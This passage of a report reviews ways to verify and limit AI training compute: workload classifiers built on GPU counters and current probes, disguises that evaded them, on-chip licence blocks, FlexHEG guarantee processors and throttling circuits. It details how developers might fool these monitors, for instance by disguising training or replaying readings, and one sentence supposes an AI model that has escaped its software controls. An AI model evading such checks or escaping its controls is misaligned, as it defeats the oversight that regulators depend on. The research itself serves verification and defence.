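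Training usually needs far more memory than inference. Under a common recipe, software keeps about 16 bytes per weight during training, covering the weight itself, the change the backward pass calculates for it, and several numbers the optimiser (the routine that updates the weights) carries from step to step. Inference at 16-bit precision needs 2 bytes per weight. A model with 7 billion weights therefore takes about 112 gigabytes to train and 14 to run, before counting intermediate results. But memory use alone can't reliably distinguish training from inference, because serving software often reserves most of a chip's free memory when it starts, and fine-tuning a small add-on can need little more memory than inference does.

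Training also produces a regular dip in the chip's power draw, because each step ends with an update of the weights, which mostly moves data to and from memory. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, recorded a chip's supply current with an external probe and found that the update was the most useful feature for recognising training. Software that reads a counter once a second can't track a dip lasting a fraction of a second, so a classifier that relies on NVML has to use slower patterns and averages.

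These sensors keep working even if a developer replaces every PyTorch routine. Unlike PyTorch's FLOP counter, they respond to custom kernels, because the chip must still draw current to multiply the matrices and use memory to hold them.

Rahman and Tajdari consider energy the hardest feature for an evader to change because, by their account, training's extra arithmetic makes it use about three times as much energy per token as inference. But the counters measure power and not the number of tokens processed, so a chip that runs at full power for an hour could be training on some quantity of text or running inference on roughly three times as much. The energy used per operation is also not fixed. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured it on Nvidia's A100 and found that it varies widely with the number format and even with the values in the matrices.

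Rules based on a single property do badly for similar reasons. One candidate is arithmetic intensity, the number of operations a program does for each byte it moves to or from memory. Rahman and Tajdari tried 286 configurations of non-training work on an H100 and found that 101 (35 per cent) fell within the range typical of training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) judges numerical precision unreliable too, since some developers already train large models in low-precision formats. A verifier has to look at several readings together and at how they change over time.

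### How a classifier reaches a verdict

Rahman and Tajdari's software divides the readings into windows of 5 to 60 seconds and describes each window with 166 numbers. Of these, 117 are basic statistics such as the mean and the range, 13 for each counter. Others measure how closely a counter's readings match its readings from a few seconds earlier, which helps detect repeating cycles, or how one counter moves with another.

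A random forest then uses these numbers to estimate the probability that the chip is training. It combines the results of 400 decision trees, each of which applies a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether average power exceeds a certain level, and ends in a label. The software chooses the tests automatically, using runs that the researchers have already labelled. The verifier decides how high the probability must be to raise an alarm. A regulator looking for a secret training run might set a low threshold and accept more false alarms, while a cloud company would probably set a higher one to avoid bothering honest customers.

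The version Rahman and Tajdari propose for real use works in two stages. It first separates AI from other computing, using all the features, and then separates training from inference, using only features that describe the pattern of activity. They left the absolute levels of power, memory and clock speed out of the second stage so that an evader would gain nothing by imitating an inference chip's typical levels.

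This approach is also fairly private. The counters don't reveal the model's weights, its training data or its settings, so a cloud company could monitor its customers without reading their code.

### From cooperative clusters to disguised training

Researchers first developed fingerprinting for computer centres whose users had no reason to disguise their work. *Catch Me If You Can* (2020) identified programs from power readings at the National Energy Research Scientific Computing Center in California. Precision and recall reached 90 per cent for most programs when only one program was running on the rack, but the paper did not analyse cases where users try to evade identification.

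In *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022) published sensor records from 3,430 AI training jobs. They hoped that better classifiers would help computer centres match jobs to suitable hardware. Given one minute of readings from seven GPU sensors, their best random forest identified which of 26 neural-network designs was being trained with 93 per cent accuracy.

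*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) brought this research into AI policy. It proposed that cloud companies classify their customers' workloads and cited a classifier by Weiss and colleagues that had reached 95 per cent accuracy. Regulators should be careful with that number because the classifier distinguished AI workloads across ten model architectures, which is a different task from separating training from inference, and the data came from a cooperative cluster.

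Rahman and Tajdari's June 2026 experiment added attempts to evade detection. They made 1,404 runs, totalling about 117 GPU-hours, on nine Nvidia GPU models ranging from a laptop's RTX 4050 to the B200 used in data centres. Of these, 867 were training, including 421 they disguised as something else. Another 352 were inference on models up to the size of DeepSeek-V3, and 185 were other activity such as scientific simulation, video processing, cryptocurrency mining and idling.

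Rahman and Tajdari's classifier correctly labelled 98.2 per cent of 30-second windows as training or not training, in runs it had not learned from. They present this headline figure as a baseline without evasion, but it covers 1,396 of the 1,404 runs, so it must include nearly all the disguised ones. When the classifier learned from eight GPU models, it was at least 99.4 per cent accurate on ordinary runs on the ninth, whichever model they left out. But a classifier that had learned from only one consumer GPU often did worse than chance on data-centre chips, so a verifier needs examples from a range of hardware.

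The false-positive rate was 3.06 per cent. A day contains 2,880 half-minute windows, so a chip that never trained anything would set off about 88 false alarms a day on average. Suppose that a cloud company has 10,000 chips and that 100 of them are secretly training. In each window, the classifier would flag about 99 of the 100 and about 303 of the other 9,900, so about three in four alarms would be false.

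Requiring several alarms in a row would probably not help much, because a program mistaken for training in one window is likely to be mistaken for it in the next. Some honest customers would then trigger alarms constantly while others never did, and the cloud company would need another way to clear the flagged customers, such as asking what they were running.

### Twenty families of disguise

Rahman and Tajdari tested the classifier against disguised training in five rounds. In each round they designed new disguises to exploit the classifier's weaknesses, then retrained it on examples of them. By the end they had 20 families of disguise. In the fifth round they gave the evader access to the classifier's internal workings (a white-box attack).

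| Round | Class of disguise | Detected by the previous classifier | Detected after retraining on other disguises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Changing how busy the chip appears | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| 2 | Using less memory, imitating other work | 20–95% | 80–100% |
| 3 | Making training resemble inference | 48–57% | 87–100% |
| 4, one chip | Combined methods | 83–100% | 98–100% |
| 4, several chips | Distributed training | 71–100% | 99.6–100% |
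| 5 | White-box attacks | 6–100% | 43–87% |

For the right-hand column, Rahman and Tajdari left out one family at a time, retrained the classifier on the others and tested it on the one left out. Its average detection rate was 95.2 per cent across the 18 families that weren't white-box attacks, and 92.2 per cent across all 20. Later papers sometimes mix up the figures. For example, Gargiulo and Kulp give 98.2 per cent as the mean for the 20 unseen families.

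An average over families is a poor guide to what a determined evader could achieve, because the evader can choose the disguise that works best. The classifier detected five of the 20 families less than 90 per cent of the time. The hardest to detect, at 42.6 per cent, was a white-box family that hid the fine-tuning of a small add-on rather than the training of a whole model. Of the other families, the hardest was one from the first round, at 59.1 per cent, so an evader could do fairly well without inside knowledge.

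The column for the previous classifier is closer to what happens when someone first tries a new kind of disguise. In the third round, that classifier's detection was about as good as chance. Once the classifier had seen examples of a disguise, it detected that disguise every time in every round. But a regulator would first have to catch an example or think of the disguise independently. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, identifies this as a general weakness of classifiers that learn from labelled examples, because the verifier can fit them only to the evasions it anticipated.

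Rahman and Tajdari call the white-box round a disaster scenario, equivalent to a developer infiltrating the regulator and stealing the classifier. But they have released their classifier so that others can try to defeat it, and if a regulator deployed that version unchanged, every evader would have the same access without theft. The regulator could instead keep the method public and retrain the classifier on its own secret examples.

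The most encouraging results are for distributed training, which matters most for rules about frontier models because any large training run has to use many chips. The classifier detected each of the four multi-GPU families at least 99.6 per cent of the time, even when it had not been trained on that family. Rahman and Tajdari attribute this partly to the distinctive traffic between chips during each training step. But none of the nine counters measures Nvidia's fast chip-to-chip links, so the classifier must be picking up indirect effects of that traffic on the counters' readings.

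### What the tests leave open

All the disguises were written in PyTorch. Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge that an evader with custom CUDA kernels could manipulate the behaviour of individual kernels, and that they did not test this. Their results therefore show that the classifier can withstand a developer who rearranges work within PyTorch, but not how it would perform against one who replaces PyTorch's routines, which is the kind of developer a regulator of frontier AI is most likely to face.

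Some of the signal may well survive, because the backward pass still requires arithmetic, the optimiser's numbers still need memory, and chips that train one model together still have to exchange data. But the classifier distinguishes training from inference by the pattern of activity over time, and whoever writes a custom kernel can control much of that timing. Optimisation that isn't meant to fool the classifier could cause errors too. DeepSeek found that its fused kernels pushed chips to their power limit, and the data used to train a classifier on ordinary PyTorch code may not include readings like that. I expect accuracy to fall, but nobody has published a measurement of how far. Now that AI agents can write kernels cheaply, a regulator could commission such a test before relying on a classifier.

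The experiment was also small. Its largest machine had eight GPUs, whereas a frontier run uses tens of thousands across many machines. Rahman and Tajdari expect the communication in such a run to keep it distinctive, which seems plausible. They tested only Nvidia chips released since 2020, so the results don't directly show whether the method works on Google's TPUs or Huawei's processors.

Their sample of honest work also lacks multi-user inference serving, a large part of what commercial data centres do, and the false-positive rate could be higher or lower for that work. Their breakdown of training runs doesn't list any reinforcement learning. A classifier could correctly label the answer-producing part of a reinforcement learning run as inference even where the rules count it as training, so a chip labelled "not training" may still have helped make a new model.

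Rahman and Tajdari argue that disguising a workload is too expensive to be worthwhile at frontier scale, but they did not establish how much their white-box attacks reduced performance. Gargiulo and Kulp tested four disguises in their own experiment and found that they slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent compared with full fine-tuning. At those rates, a developer would need about 1.4 to 3.3 times as many chip-hours. The upper figure would make most commercial projects unviable, but a state that badly wanted a secret model might well accept the lower one.

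### Reading more detail with a profiler

A verifier could try to make up for the coarseness of NVML readings by using a profiler, a debugging tool that records what each kernel does. *Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to check a model's size during inference. Its code, published on GitHub by sept-usc, uses Nvidia's Nsight Compute profiler to test whether a model is at least as large as a cloud company claims, or no larger than a stated maximum. The maximum-size test includes attempts to disguise a model by splitting its layers into smaller operations. The method is useful for a customer who suspects that a company is serving a cheaper model than promised, but it doesn't detect training.

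Rahman and Tajdari put Wave's overhead at 1,200 to 5,300 per cent, so a job takes 13 to 54 times as long. A verifier could limit the slowdown by profiling only a sample of the work. Profiling one part in a thousand would slow the whole job by about 1.2 to 5.3 per cent. That might be acceptable for an occasional inspection, though the verifier would learn nothing directly about the other 99.9 per cent.

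Cloud companies also have security reasons to keep profilers out. In *ShadowScope*, Almusaddar, Williams and colleagues (2025) used performance counters to detect attacks that alter a GPU program as it runs. They note that software access to these counters is often disabled because they can leak information about one user's work to another. According to Anthropic's paper on confidential inference, counters and debugging traces are also switched off inside trusted execution environments, which are areas of a machine that hardware protects even from its operating system. A developer that protects its model this way may have a good reason to refuse a profiler, so the refusal is weak evidence of cheating.

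ShadowScope's design also assumes that nobody can tamper with the chip's counting unit or the data it collects. Finer measurements still require that assumption.

### Three conditions for trusting the readings

Rahman and Tajdari conclude that defenders are "structurally favored", basing this partly on the energy a backward pass requires. That physical limit applies to the power a chip draws, but not to the power figure the driver reports.

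Rahman and Tajdari compared NVML's power readings on a desktop computer with a meter at the wall socket. For ordinary workloads, wall power rose by 0.97 watts for every one-watt rise in NVML's reading, so the counter is reasonably accurate when nobody interferes with it. They say that a monitoring system needs three protections to rely on the counter when somebody might interfere.

- **An untampered reading path.** The monitor must get its values from a source that the evader can't alter, such as a protected part of the chip's firmware. Otherwise software with enough privileges can simply return false ones.
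- **Signed transmission.** The chip must sign the readings with a key held in hardware, and each message must be tied to a particular moment. Without this, an evader could send old readings from permitted work in place of current ones.
- **A verified monitor.** The verifier needs proof that the monitoring program and its classifier are the approved versions. An evader could otherwise install one that labels everything as inference.

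All three have to hold together, since accurate and properly signed readings are no help if the program that interprets them is a fake.

The cloud company can already provide most of this for tenants on shared machines. It reads the counters from beneath the tenant's software and runs the classifier on its own systems, as the experiment simulated. The detection rates are therefore a fair guide for tenants who use PyTorch, though the doubts about custom kernels and large clusters remain. Defenders seem to have the advantage here, because a long training run gives the cloud company thousands of windows in which to notice something odd, and the company can then ask the customer to explain it.

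Fingerprinting would also help detect tenants who split a training run between several cloud companies to stay below a reporting threshold. Proposals for detecting this depend on each company recognising the training on its own machines. If a tenant could pass training off as inference, the companies would not know to count it towards the run's total.

The regulator still has to trust the cloud company, which may not want to report a large customer, especially one it has invested in. The protection also disappears if the customer rents a bare machine and controls the driver. The cloud company may still be able to read power and temperature through the server's separate management controller, but it would have to test a classifier on that smaller set of readings.

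None of the detection rates apply, because the operator controls the host. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that an operator could make up readings, or replay those from an authorised workload while a hidden one runs. No classifier, however much improved, can detect this, because the false readings may match those from real inference. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) starts from a similar premise, that current GPUs offer little telemetry a verifier can trust.

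Kimpson and colleagues state that the tamper-resistant reading paths and attested monitoring firmware this would require "do not yet exist". Signed firmware is a starting point, but attesting the software a chip started with doesn't prove that each power reading it later sends is genuine. So when the operator is the adversary, the claim that defenders are favoured applies only to hardware that nobody has built yet. A verifier could compare the counters with an external power meter, which would make crude falsification riskier. Without such a check, counter data from a developer's own data centre is more detailed self-reporting, and a regulator should give it about as much weight as the developer's job log.

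## Meters and limits built into the hardware

A chip could count its own operations, or stop after a set number, without relying on software that the operator controls. Custom kernels couldn't avoid a well-designed meter, because even hand-written machine code has to use the chip's arithmetic units. Engineers have proposed building such a meter from counters that chips already have, from thousands of small circuits spread across the chip, or from a separate processor in a sealed case. These designs differ in how much they would reveal about the work and how hard they would be to disable.

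### Counters already on the chip

The cheapest option is to reuse the debugging counters on chips such as Nvidia's H100. Ansari describes a proposal from the research institute RAND to add logic that caps each counter at a limit set by a licence (a signed permission to use the chip). These counters also count the custom matrix multiplications that PyTorch's counter would miss. Another RAND analysis suggests that the share of multiply-and-add instructions could help separate AI from other work. But the count doesn't show which model the arithmetic was for, or whether it was part of training.

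Anyone who controls the host can currently defeat these counters, because their readings leave the chip through the driver. If the vendor wrote firmware that signed the readings first, an attacker would need to control the device itself. According to Petrie and Aarne's *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), each Nvidia GPU reportedly contains 10 to 40 small general-purpose processors that might run this firmware. Secure Boot stops a chip from running firmware without the vendor's signature, but Petrie and Aarne warn that physical attacks can defeat it on devices that lack extra protection.

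This approach needs no new chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) roughly estimates that a firmware update could put licences on existing chips within a year. Today's chips have the counters but lack a protected path for reading them.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* points out that a developer could also get around a cap on each chip by splitting a large training run into smaller ones that each stay under the cap. To total the compute behind one model, a verifier needs a record of which chips worked together and which results they reused.

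### Licence circuits spread across the chip

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building thousands of independent "security blocks" into each chip. Each block would perform a small but essential job, such as routing data, and would stop when its licence ran out.

When the chip powers on, every block has an allowance of zero. The block generates a random number, which the chip's owner passes to whoever authorises its use. The authoriser signs the number with a private key and returns it as a licence. The block checks the signature against a public key that the manufacturer has wired into the circuit, then adds a fixed amount to its allowance. Each operation reduces the allowance by one, and at zero the block stops. An old licence won't work again because each request uses a new number. The chip stops without new licences, so nobody has to send it an "off" signal,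 which might not reach a chip in a shielded room.

The circuit that checks the signature takes up most of the block's area. A compact version needs about 9,000 logic gates, or roughly 36,000 transistors, and Petrie estimates about 40,000 transistors for the whole block. Ten thousand blocks would need 400 million transistors, which is 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion on an H100. Ansari thinks 40,000 would barely be enough once designers add protection against power analysis and deliberate voltage faults. But even if those protections tripled the size of each block, 10,000 blocks would use only 1.5 per cent of the transistors, so the objection doesn't rule out the design.

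With these blocks, the authoriser would know how much use it had licensed, but not whether the chip was training a model or running a weather simulation. The design is therefore better suited to limiting a chip's total use than to checking what a developer says the chip was used for.

Custom code could defeat the blocks if it could do useful work using only parts of the chip that no block controls. Petrie proposes auditing the chip's layout to make sure several blocks guard every path. An evader would then need control of the device and would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the logic around them. On the most advanced chips, the circuit features are too small for common editing tools to resolve, and each chip would need thousands of edits. Petrie is mainly concerned with a secret project that has about a billion dollars and is trying to unlock more than 10,000 chips, and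 a state with its own chip laboratories would be harder to defend against.

The authoriser's private key is a weaker point, because anyone who stole it could issue licences without touching a chip. Petrie suggests requiring several parties to sign together and using different keys for different batches of chips. He also recommends mixing block designs, including some that use no cryptography, in case someone finds a flaw in one algorithm. Ansari reported in April 2026 that nobody had fabricated any of this or tested it against physical attack.

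### A separate guarantee processor

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG) would collect much more information. The main parts are a guarantee processor, which monitors the AI chip and checks the chip's computations against agreed rules, and a secure enclosure that protects both from tampering. The guarantee processor could report that a training run stayed below a limit without revealing the model or its data. Authorised parties could update the rules after installation.

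In the strongest version that Petrie and Aarne describe, all data entering or leaving the chip passes through a component called an interlock, which the guarantee processor can access directly. They consider the network card the most promising place for third parties to build one. A card there can observe traffic between machines and may also be able to read the AI chip's main memory. An interlock doesn't require much trust in the chip's designer, so it could help a verifier inspect a company such as Google that makes its own chips. Petrie and Aarne suggest publishing the guarantee processor's design, or fitting three from different manufacturers and acting on the majority result.

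The guarantee processor still needs a way to determine what the chip is computing. Developers could be restricted to an approved framework, but that would rule out most custom kernels and the savings they bring. Petrie and Aarne prefer that the developer's software declare each operation as it happens, such as the multiplication of two particular matrices. The guarantee processor would then recompute a random part of the result. This works with any kernel because the processor checks the result against the declared operation, regardless of the code that produced it.

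For this job, Petrie and Aarne suggest a guarantee processor about as powerful as one of the 192 processing units on an Nvidia Blackwell chip. Recomputing samples could catch false declarations, but would not by itself rule out undeclared work by the developer. They leave open how far power, timing and other readings could help rule it out.

They give a more complete method for counting the FLOP behind a model trained on many chips. Suppose chip A does 2,000 operations and sends its result to chip B, which does 1,000 more and sends the result back. If each chip kept only a single total, B would report 3,000, A would add its own 2,000 again, and the count would reach 5,000, even though the chips did only 3,000 operations.

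To avoid this, each interlock keeps a separate entry for every chip whose work could have influenced its data. It attaches the full list to all data it sends, and the receiving interlock keeps the higher figure for each chip. A's list then shows 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B. For a million chips, the list would take about 30 megabytes, far less than the gigabytes that chips exchange during training.

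A developer could try to reset the count by exporting a partly trained model and bringing it back as ordinary data. The interlock would therefore record a hash of incoming data and admit large amounts only if an auditor had inspected them or there was proof that the data had existed for some time. With a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP per workload and a delay of three months, a developer would need about 30 months to reach 10²⁷ FLOP in stages. The method still depends on each chip's own count, which would come from its performance counters, the kernels sent to it or its power use.

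The interlock also has to encrypt traffic so that nobody can change it outside the enclosure. Petrie and Aarne estimate that this would take the equivalent of 0.5 per cent of an H100's computing power for traffic to the wider network, 3 per cent for the fast links between chips and 11 per cent for main memory. They treat a 1 to 2 per cent rise in total cost as a rough limit in ordinary use, or 5 per cent if regulations require the system. Ansari says it is not yet known how much performance a chip would lose if all its traffic passed through a guarantee processor.

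The enclosure may be the harder part to build, since it has to let out as much as 1,200 watts of heat from each chip while keeping tools and probes out. It also makes repairs difficult. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, training was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, and confirmed hardware problems caused 78 per cent of the unexpected interruptions. A sealed case holding many chips would need spares inside, or inspectors would have to supervise frequent repairs.

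Controlling the host wouldn't be enough to defeat a correctly built interlock. A flaw in its firmware or rules might let an evader past, for example if the rules misclassify a program. Otherwise, the evader would have to open the enclosure or compromise the hardware before delivery. Petrie and Aarne think states can probably break the best current enclosures, though they can't estimate the cost per device.

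One FlexHEG prototype takes detailed power measurements, but the complete system does not exist. Petrie and Aarne propose a development programme costing $10 million to $100 million. They think deployment could follow in two to four years if the parts fit easily into existing machines, and would take longer if chip designers had to build them in.

### Limits on links between chips

Chips training a model together normally have to exchange large amounts of data at every step. A regulator could therefore restrict large training runs by limiting how many chips can communicate at full speed.

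RAND's "Fixed Set" proposal would allow fast communication only within a preauthorised group of chips, called a pod. Chips could still communicate with the rest of the data centre, but much more slowly. Ansari mentions a proposed limit of 1 gigabyte per second outside the pod, which came from a request for comment by the US Bureau of Industry and Security. By comparison, the H100's fast links run at 900 gigabytes per second.

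Encryption is one way to enforce the group's membership. The operator would declare which chips needed to work together, and each guarantee processor would send the key for its outgoing data only to those chips. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that encrypted links could help verify a cluster's size even if nobody limited it. A verifier could then check whether a developer had combined several supposedly separate clusters.

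A limit on link speed becomes less effective as developers learn to train with less communication. DeepSeek's custom communication code, for example, made up for much of the H800's slower links. Newer methods go further by letting groups of chips train separately for long periods before combining their results. Ansari cites INTELLECT-1, a model whose training synchronised once every 38 minutes, and reports that startups have trained models with up to 10 billion weights across continents over ordinary internet connections.

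The effect of a bandwidth limit depends on the size of the model. At 2 bytes per weight, an update for a 10-billion-weight model is 20 gigabytes. A link limited to 1 gigabyte per second would carry it in 20 seconds, less than 1 per cent of a 38-minute interval. An update for a trillion-weight model would take about 33 minutes, so the limit would be a serious obstacle unless the pod could divide the update among many links. A rule would therefore have to state whether its limit applied to each chip or to the pod as a whole.

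An evader who controls only the program can reduce the effect of a link limit, though removing the limit requires control of the device. Link limits are therefore more vulnerable to custom code than an operation counter is. Ansari found no quantitative analysis of what limit would prevent frontier training while permitting scientific computing, and rates limits built into the chip as speculative. Using the links to verify a cluster's membership looks more durable than relying on slow links to prevent training.

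### Slowing chosen kinds of work

American export controls already restrict a chip's total processing performance, its bandwidth and its performance relative to its size, as *Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions* (Ning and Wentzlaff, 2025) describes. These limits apply to the chip as sold, whatever program it later runs. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma, Forzani and colleagues, July 2026) proposes circuits that could slow particular kinds of AI work while a chip is running.

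The designs restrict parts of the chip's memory system and were tested mainly on two stages of inference in a simulation of Nvidia's A100. In the first stage, prefill, the model processes the whole prompt at once and repeatedly reuses data from the L2 cache, a shared on-chip memory. In the second, decode, it produces the answer token by token. Cutting the cache to an eighth of its size reduced prefill performance by 80 per cent and decode performance by only 3 per cent. Making the cache eight times slower to respond reduced decode performance by 80 per cent and prefill performance by 3 per cent.

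The circuits would be small. Three of the four designs need roughly 5,000 to 11,000 flip-flops (circuits that each store one bit), and the fourth uses only those already on the chip. In the slowest case, prefill settled at its new speed within about 80,000 clock cycles, which is less than a tenth of a millisecond on an A100.

These circuits slow any program that depends heavily on the restricted part, whether or not it is AI, and a separate system has to decide when to trigger them. Ma and colleagues designed them mainly to restrain an AI model that has escaped its software controls, and they assume that neither the model nor a human attacker can alter the chip. Their main tests used kernels from an optimised Nvidia library. A developer who knew about the restriction could probably recover some speed with kernels that relied less on the slowed part, so a regulator shouldn't treat the 80 per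 cent loss as guaranteed. The published evidence also comes from simulation, not a manufactured chip.

### Whether tamper evidence is enough

*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), a memo seeking funding and research teams, called for "no technically viable means to bypass the check" without permanently disabling the device, even through sophisticated physical tampering. It argued that penalties might come too late if a violation led to a catastrophe. Its goal was to have compelling prototypes by the end of 2025. In April 2026, Ansari still found no fabricated FlexHEG system that anyone had tested against physical attack.

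Ansari argues for tamper-evident hardware by considering what each kind of evader could do. Commercial developers would mostly look for weaknesses in software, which existing protections can address in principle. States could alter individual chips in a laboratory, but doing this to thousands of chips would be slow and expensive, and inspectors could then look for the damage.

Random sampling makes inspection more practical. If an operator tampered with 2,000 of the 20,000 chips in a cluster, a random sample of 50 would include at least one altered chip more than 99 per cent of the time. This assumes the operator can't withhold the altered chips and the inspector can recognise the damage. Neither is certain, since operators can report chips as lost, and attackers have reportedly broken some Cold War seals. Sampling also wouldn't help if every chip left the factory with the same hidden flaw.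 Ansari considers this kind of supply-chain attack the more serious threat from states, and a state might help design or manufacture the hardware meant to monitor it.

Petrie and Aarne resolve much of the disagreement by separating two uses of the hardware. Tamper-evident hardware is enough to verify what a developer has already done, because a developer or state that wants to appear compliant has to avoid discovery. Guaranteeing what a chip will do in future requires hardware that disables itself before an attacker can remove the controls, because a state that openly leaves a treaty no longer cares whether inspectors find broken seals.

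Tamper evidence is the better near-term standard for verification, but inspectors have to visit often enough to find tampering in time to act. A cluster of 100,000 H100s could finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about a month, so inspectors who visit quarterly might discover tampering only after the run had finished. Fear of exposure doesn't always deter companies either. Petrie and Aarne point to the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which dozens of employees helped make cars pass tests they should have failed.

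### How ready the hardware is

Ansari's April 2026 taxonomy rates 20 mechanisms for monitoring, verifying or enforcing rules on compute. Some have different ratings for different versions. These examples show the range:

| Ansari's rating | Examples |
|---|---|
| Deployable now | Cloud billing records, physical inspection, export controls |
| Near term | Chip registries, customer identity checks |
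| Needs research and development | On-chip metering, cryptographic proof of training, FlexHEG, hardware off-switches |
| Speculative | On-chip link limits, joint cryptographic approval of training runs |

The mechanisms that Ansari considers most important for a treaty are mostly in the third row. Physical inspection is the main exception, because it suits a treaty and inspectors could start now. The ratings are one researcher's judgement based on published work, so they may miss progress that a company or government has made in secret.

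Ansari rated workload classification as deployable only where users cooperate, partly because nobody had systematically tested whether users could evade it. Rahman and Tajdari have since tested this for cloud tenants who write in PyTorch, but not for operators. Ma and colleagues have added detailed circuits to the enforcement proposals, but tested the circuits only in simulation, which isn't enough to move the proposals out of the research stage.

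Even a successful design would take years to have an effect. Ansari cites an estimate from *Secure, Governable Chips*, a 2024 report by the think tank CNAS, that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop the new chips, which would then take four years to spread widely enough. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in FlexHEG parts would take 3.7 to 7.9 years in total to displace older ones in frontier development. If a manufacturer started at the beginning of 2027, the two estimates together suggest that the new chips would be in wide enough use sometime between late 2030 and the end of 2034. Ansari suggests that the concentration of chipmaking in a few firms, which makes it possible to enforce a requirement to use such a design, might last only until about 2032, or perhaps 2036.

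Chips already sold would remain outside the system for much of that time. Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that governments should regulate new chips anyway, just as they phased out leaded petrol and ozone-depleting chemicals. The share of unmonitored compute would then fall as new chips replaced old ones.

The comparison is imperfect because every reduction in pollution helps, whereas a developer needs only one large enough cluster of old chips to train a prohibited model. Chips too slow for frontier development can still contribute to a training run above a fixed threshold. Until the old chips wear out, a treaty that relies on new hardware will also need an inventory of existing chips. Firmware updates or add-on guarantee processors could cover some of them, but an operator could remove an add-on more easily than a circuit inside the chip.

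## Measuring power with sensors the operator does not control

Counter readings leave a chip through software that the operator controls, and chips with protected meters are still years away. A sensor outside the chip avoids both problems because the verifier can own it, fit it to machines already in use, and read it without going through the driver or the firmware. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes combining such sensors with a separate cluster of trusted chips. The trusted chips would repeat some of the declared work to check that it is genuine, and power meters would show whether the declared work accounts for all the computing at the site.

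Until recently there was little evidence that this could work against an operator who tries to cheat. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* listed power draw among several measures that might "speculatively" distinguish training from inference. Four studies published between September and November 2026 tested what power and current readings reveal. Two took readings from a single chip with an external probe, one measured how much computation an operator could hide within a given amount of energy, and one simulated a meter for a whole data centre.

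### What a probe on the cable picks up

Gargiulo and Kulp used a Rogowski probe, a loop of coiled wire that clips around a cable. When the current in the cable changes, the magnetic field around it changes too, which produces a small voltage in the coil. The probe's electronics turn that voltage into a record of how the current rose and fell. The probe doesn't touch the conductor or exchange data with the chip.

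They clipped the probe around the supply cables of one Nvidia H200 NVL, a data-centre GPU built as a plug-in card, and recorded 10 million readings a second, compared with one a second for Rahman and Tajdari's counters. But the probe measures only current, and it can't detect current that is steady or varies more slowly than about 34 cycles per second. Its trace therefore shows the pattern of the chip's activity but not how much energy the chip used, which a verifier would need a different meter to measure.

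The probe is fast enough to record the dip in power at each weight update, which slower counter readings miss. Power falls because the arithmetic units spend most of the update waiting for data from memory. An H200 can move about 4.8 terabytes a second to or from memory, so an update that moves 100 gigabytes takes at least 20 milliseconds. Inference never updates the weights, so it doesn't produce this dip.

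The verifier may not need such fast equipment. Almost all the signal from AI work lies below 20,000 cycles per second. When Gargiulo and Kulp cut the sampling rate to about 38,000 readings a second, their classifier's accuracy fell only from 97 to 95 per cent.

Like the counters, the probe responds to custom kernels, but replacing the driver doesn't affect it. To falsify the reading, the operator would have to physically tamper with the probe or the cable. An operator who controls the program can still try to disguise the work, but only by changing the work itself, which usually slows it down.

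### Disguised training on one chip

Gargiulo and Kulp first made 930 five-second recordings of undisguised work. The recordings covered inference and three kinds of training on 17 openly available models with 4 to 21 billion weights, along with 25 non-AI workloads such as sorting, copying memory and idling. A two-stage random forest, similar to Rahman and Tajdari's, classified the recordings using 30 features. Most of these features describe how much of the signal lies at each frequency, and none depends on the size of the current. When tested on models that were not in its training data, the classifier correctly identified 97 per cent of recordings as training, inference or non-AI.

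Gargiulo and Kulp then made 680 recordings of training disguised as inference, using four disguises on all 17 models. The table gives the detection rates as ranges that allow for differences between models. For four of the models, they also reported how much slower the disguised training was than ordinary fine-tuning of the whole model.

| Disguise | Detected by a classifier that knew no disguises | Detected after learning from the other three | Training speed lost |
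|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting up the weight update | 100% | 100% | 28.1–55.8% |
| Slowing the chip | 74–92% | 100% | 39.1–41.7% |
| Mixing training with inference | 80–100% | 99–100% | 48.1–56.2% |
| Training a small add-on, mixed with inference | 30–74% | 48–88% | 33.8–69.3% |
| The same, with an added detection rule | 90–100% | 98–100% | 33.8–69.3% |

The add-on disguise was also the hardest type for the counter-based classifier. Its updates take up only about 1 per cent of a five-second recording, so features calculated over the whole recording hardly change. Gargiulo and Kulp added a rule that relabels a recording from inference to training if the current drops far enough below its usual level for about 20 milliseconds and most of the remaining signal is at low frequencies. The frequency test is meant to exclude pauses, when the chip also draws less current but the remaining signal is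 mostly high-frequency noise.

They set the depth the rule requires so that it wouldn't relabel any of their genuine inference or non-AI recordings. The lack of extra false alarms on those recordings is therefore little evidence of how the rule would do elsewhere. It did raise some extra false alarms on recordings they had not used to set the depth.

The losses from disguise are encouraging for a verifier. The smallest loss in the table, 28.1 per cent, came from a disguise that the classifier caught every time. With the add-on disguise, the loss was 62 to 69 per cent on three of the four models, so an operator would need about 2.6 to 3.3 times as many chip-hours. On the fourth model the loss was 33.8 per cent, or about 1.5 times as many chip-hours. This disguise also trains only a small fraction of the weights, which limits what the model can learn, so it's better suited to adapting an existing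 model than to building a new one.

One weakness is that Gargiulo and Kulp's honest inference recordings contain only prefill (reading the prompt) and no decode (writing the answer), although a commercial service does both.

### Comparing the current with declared work

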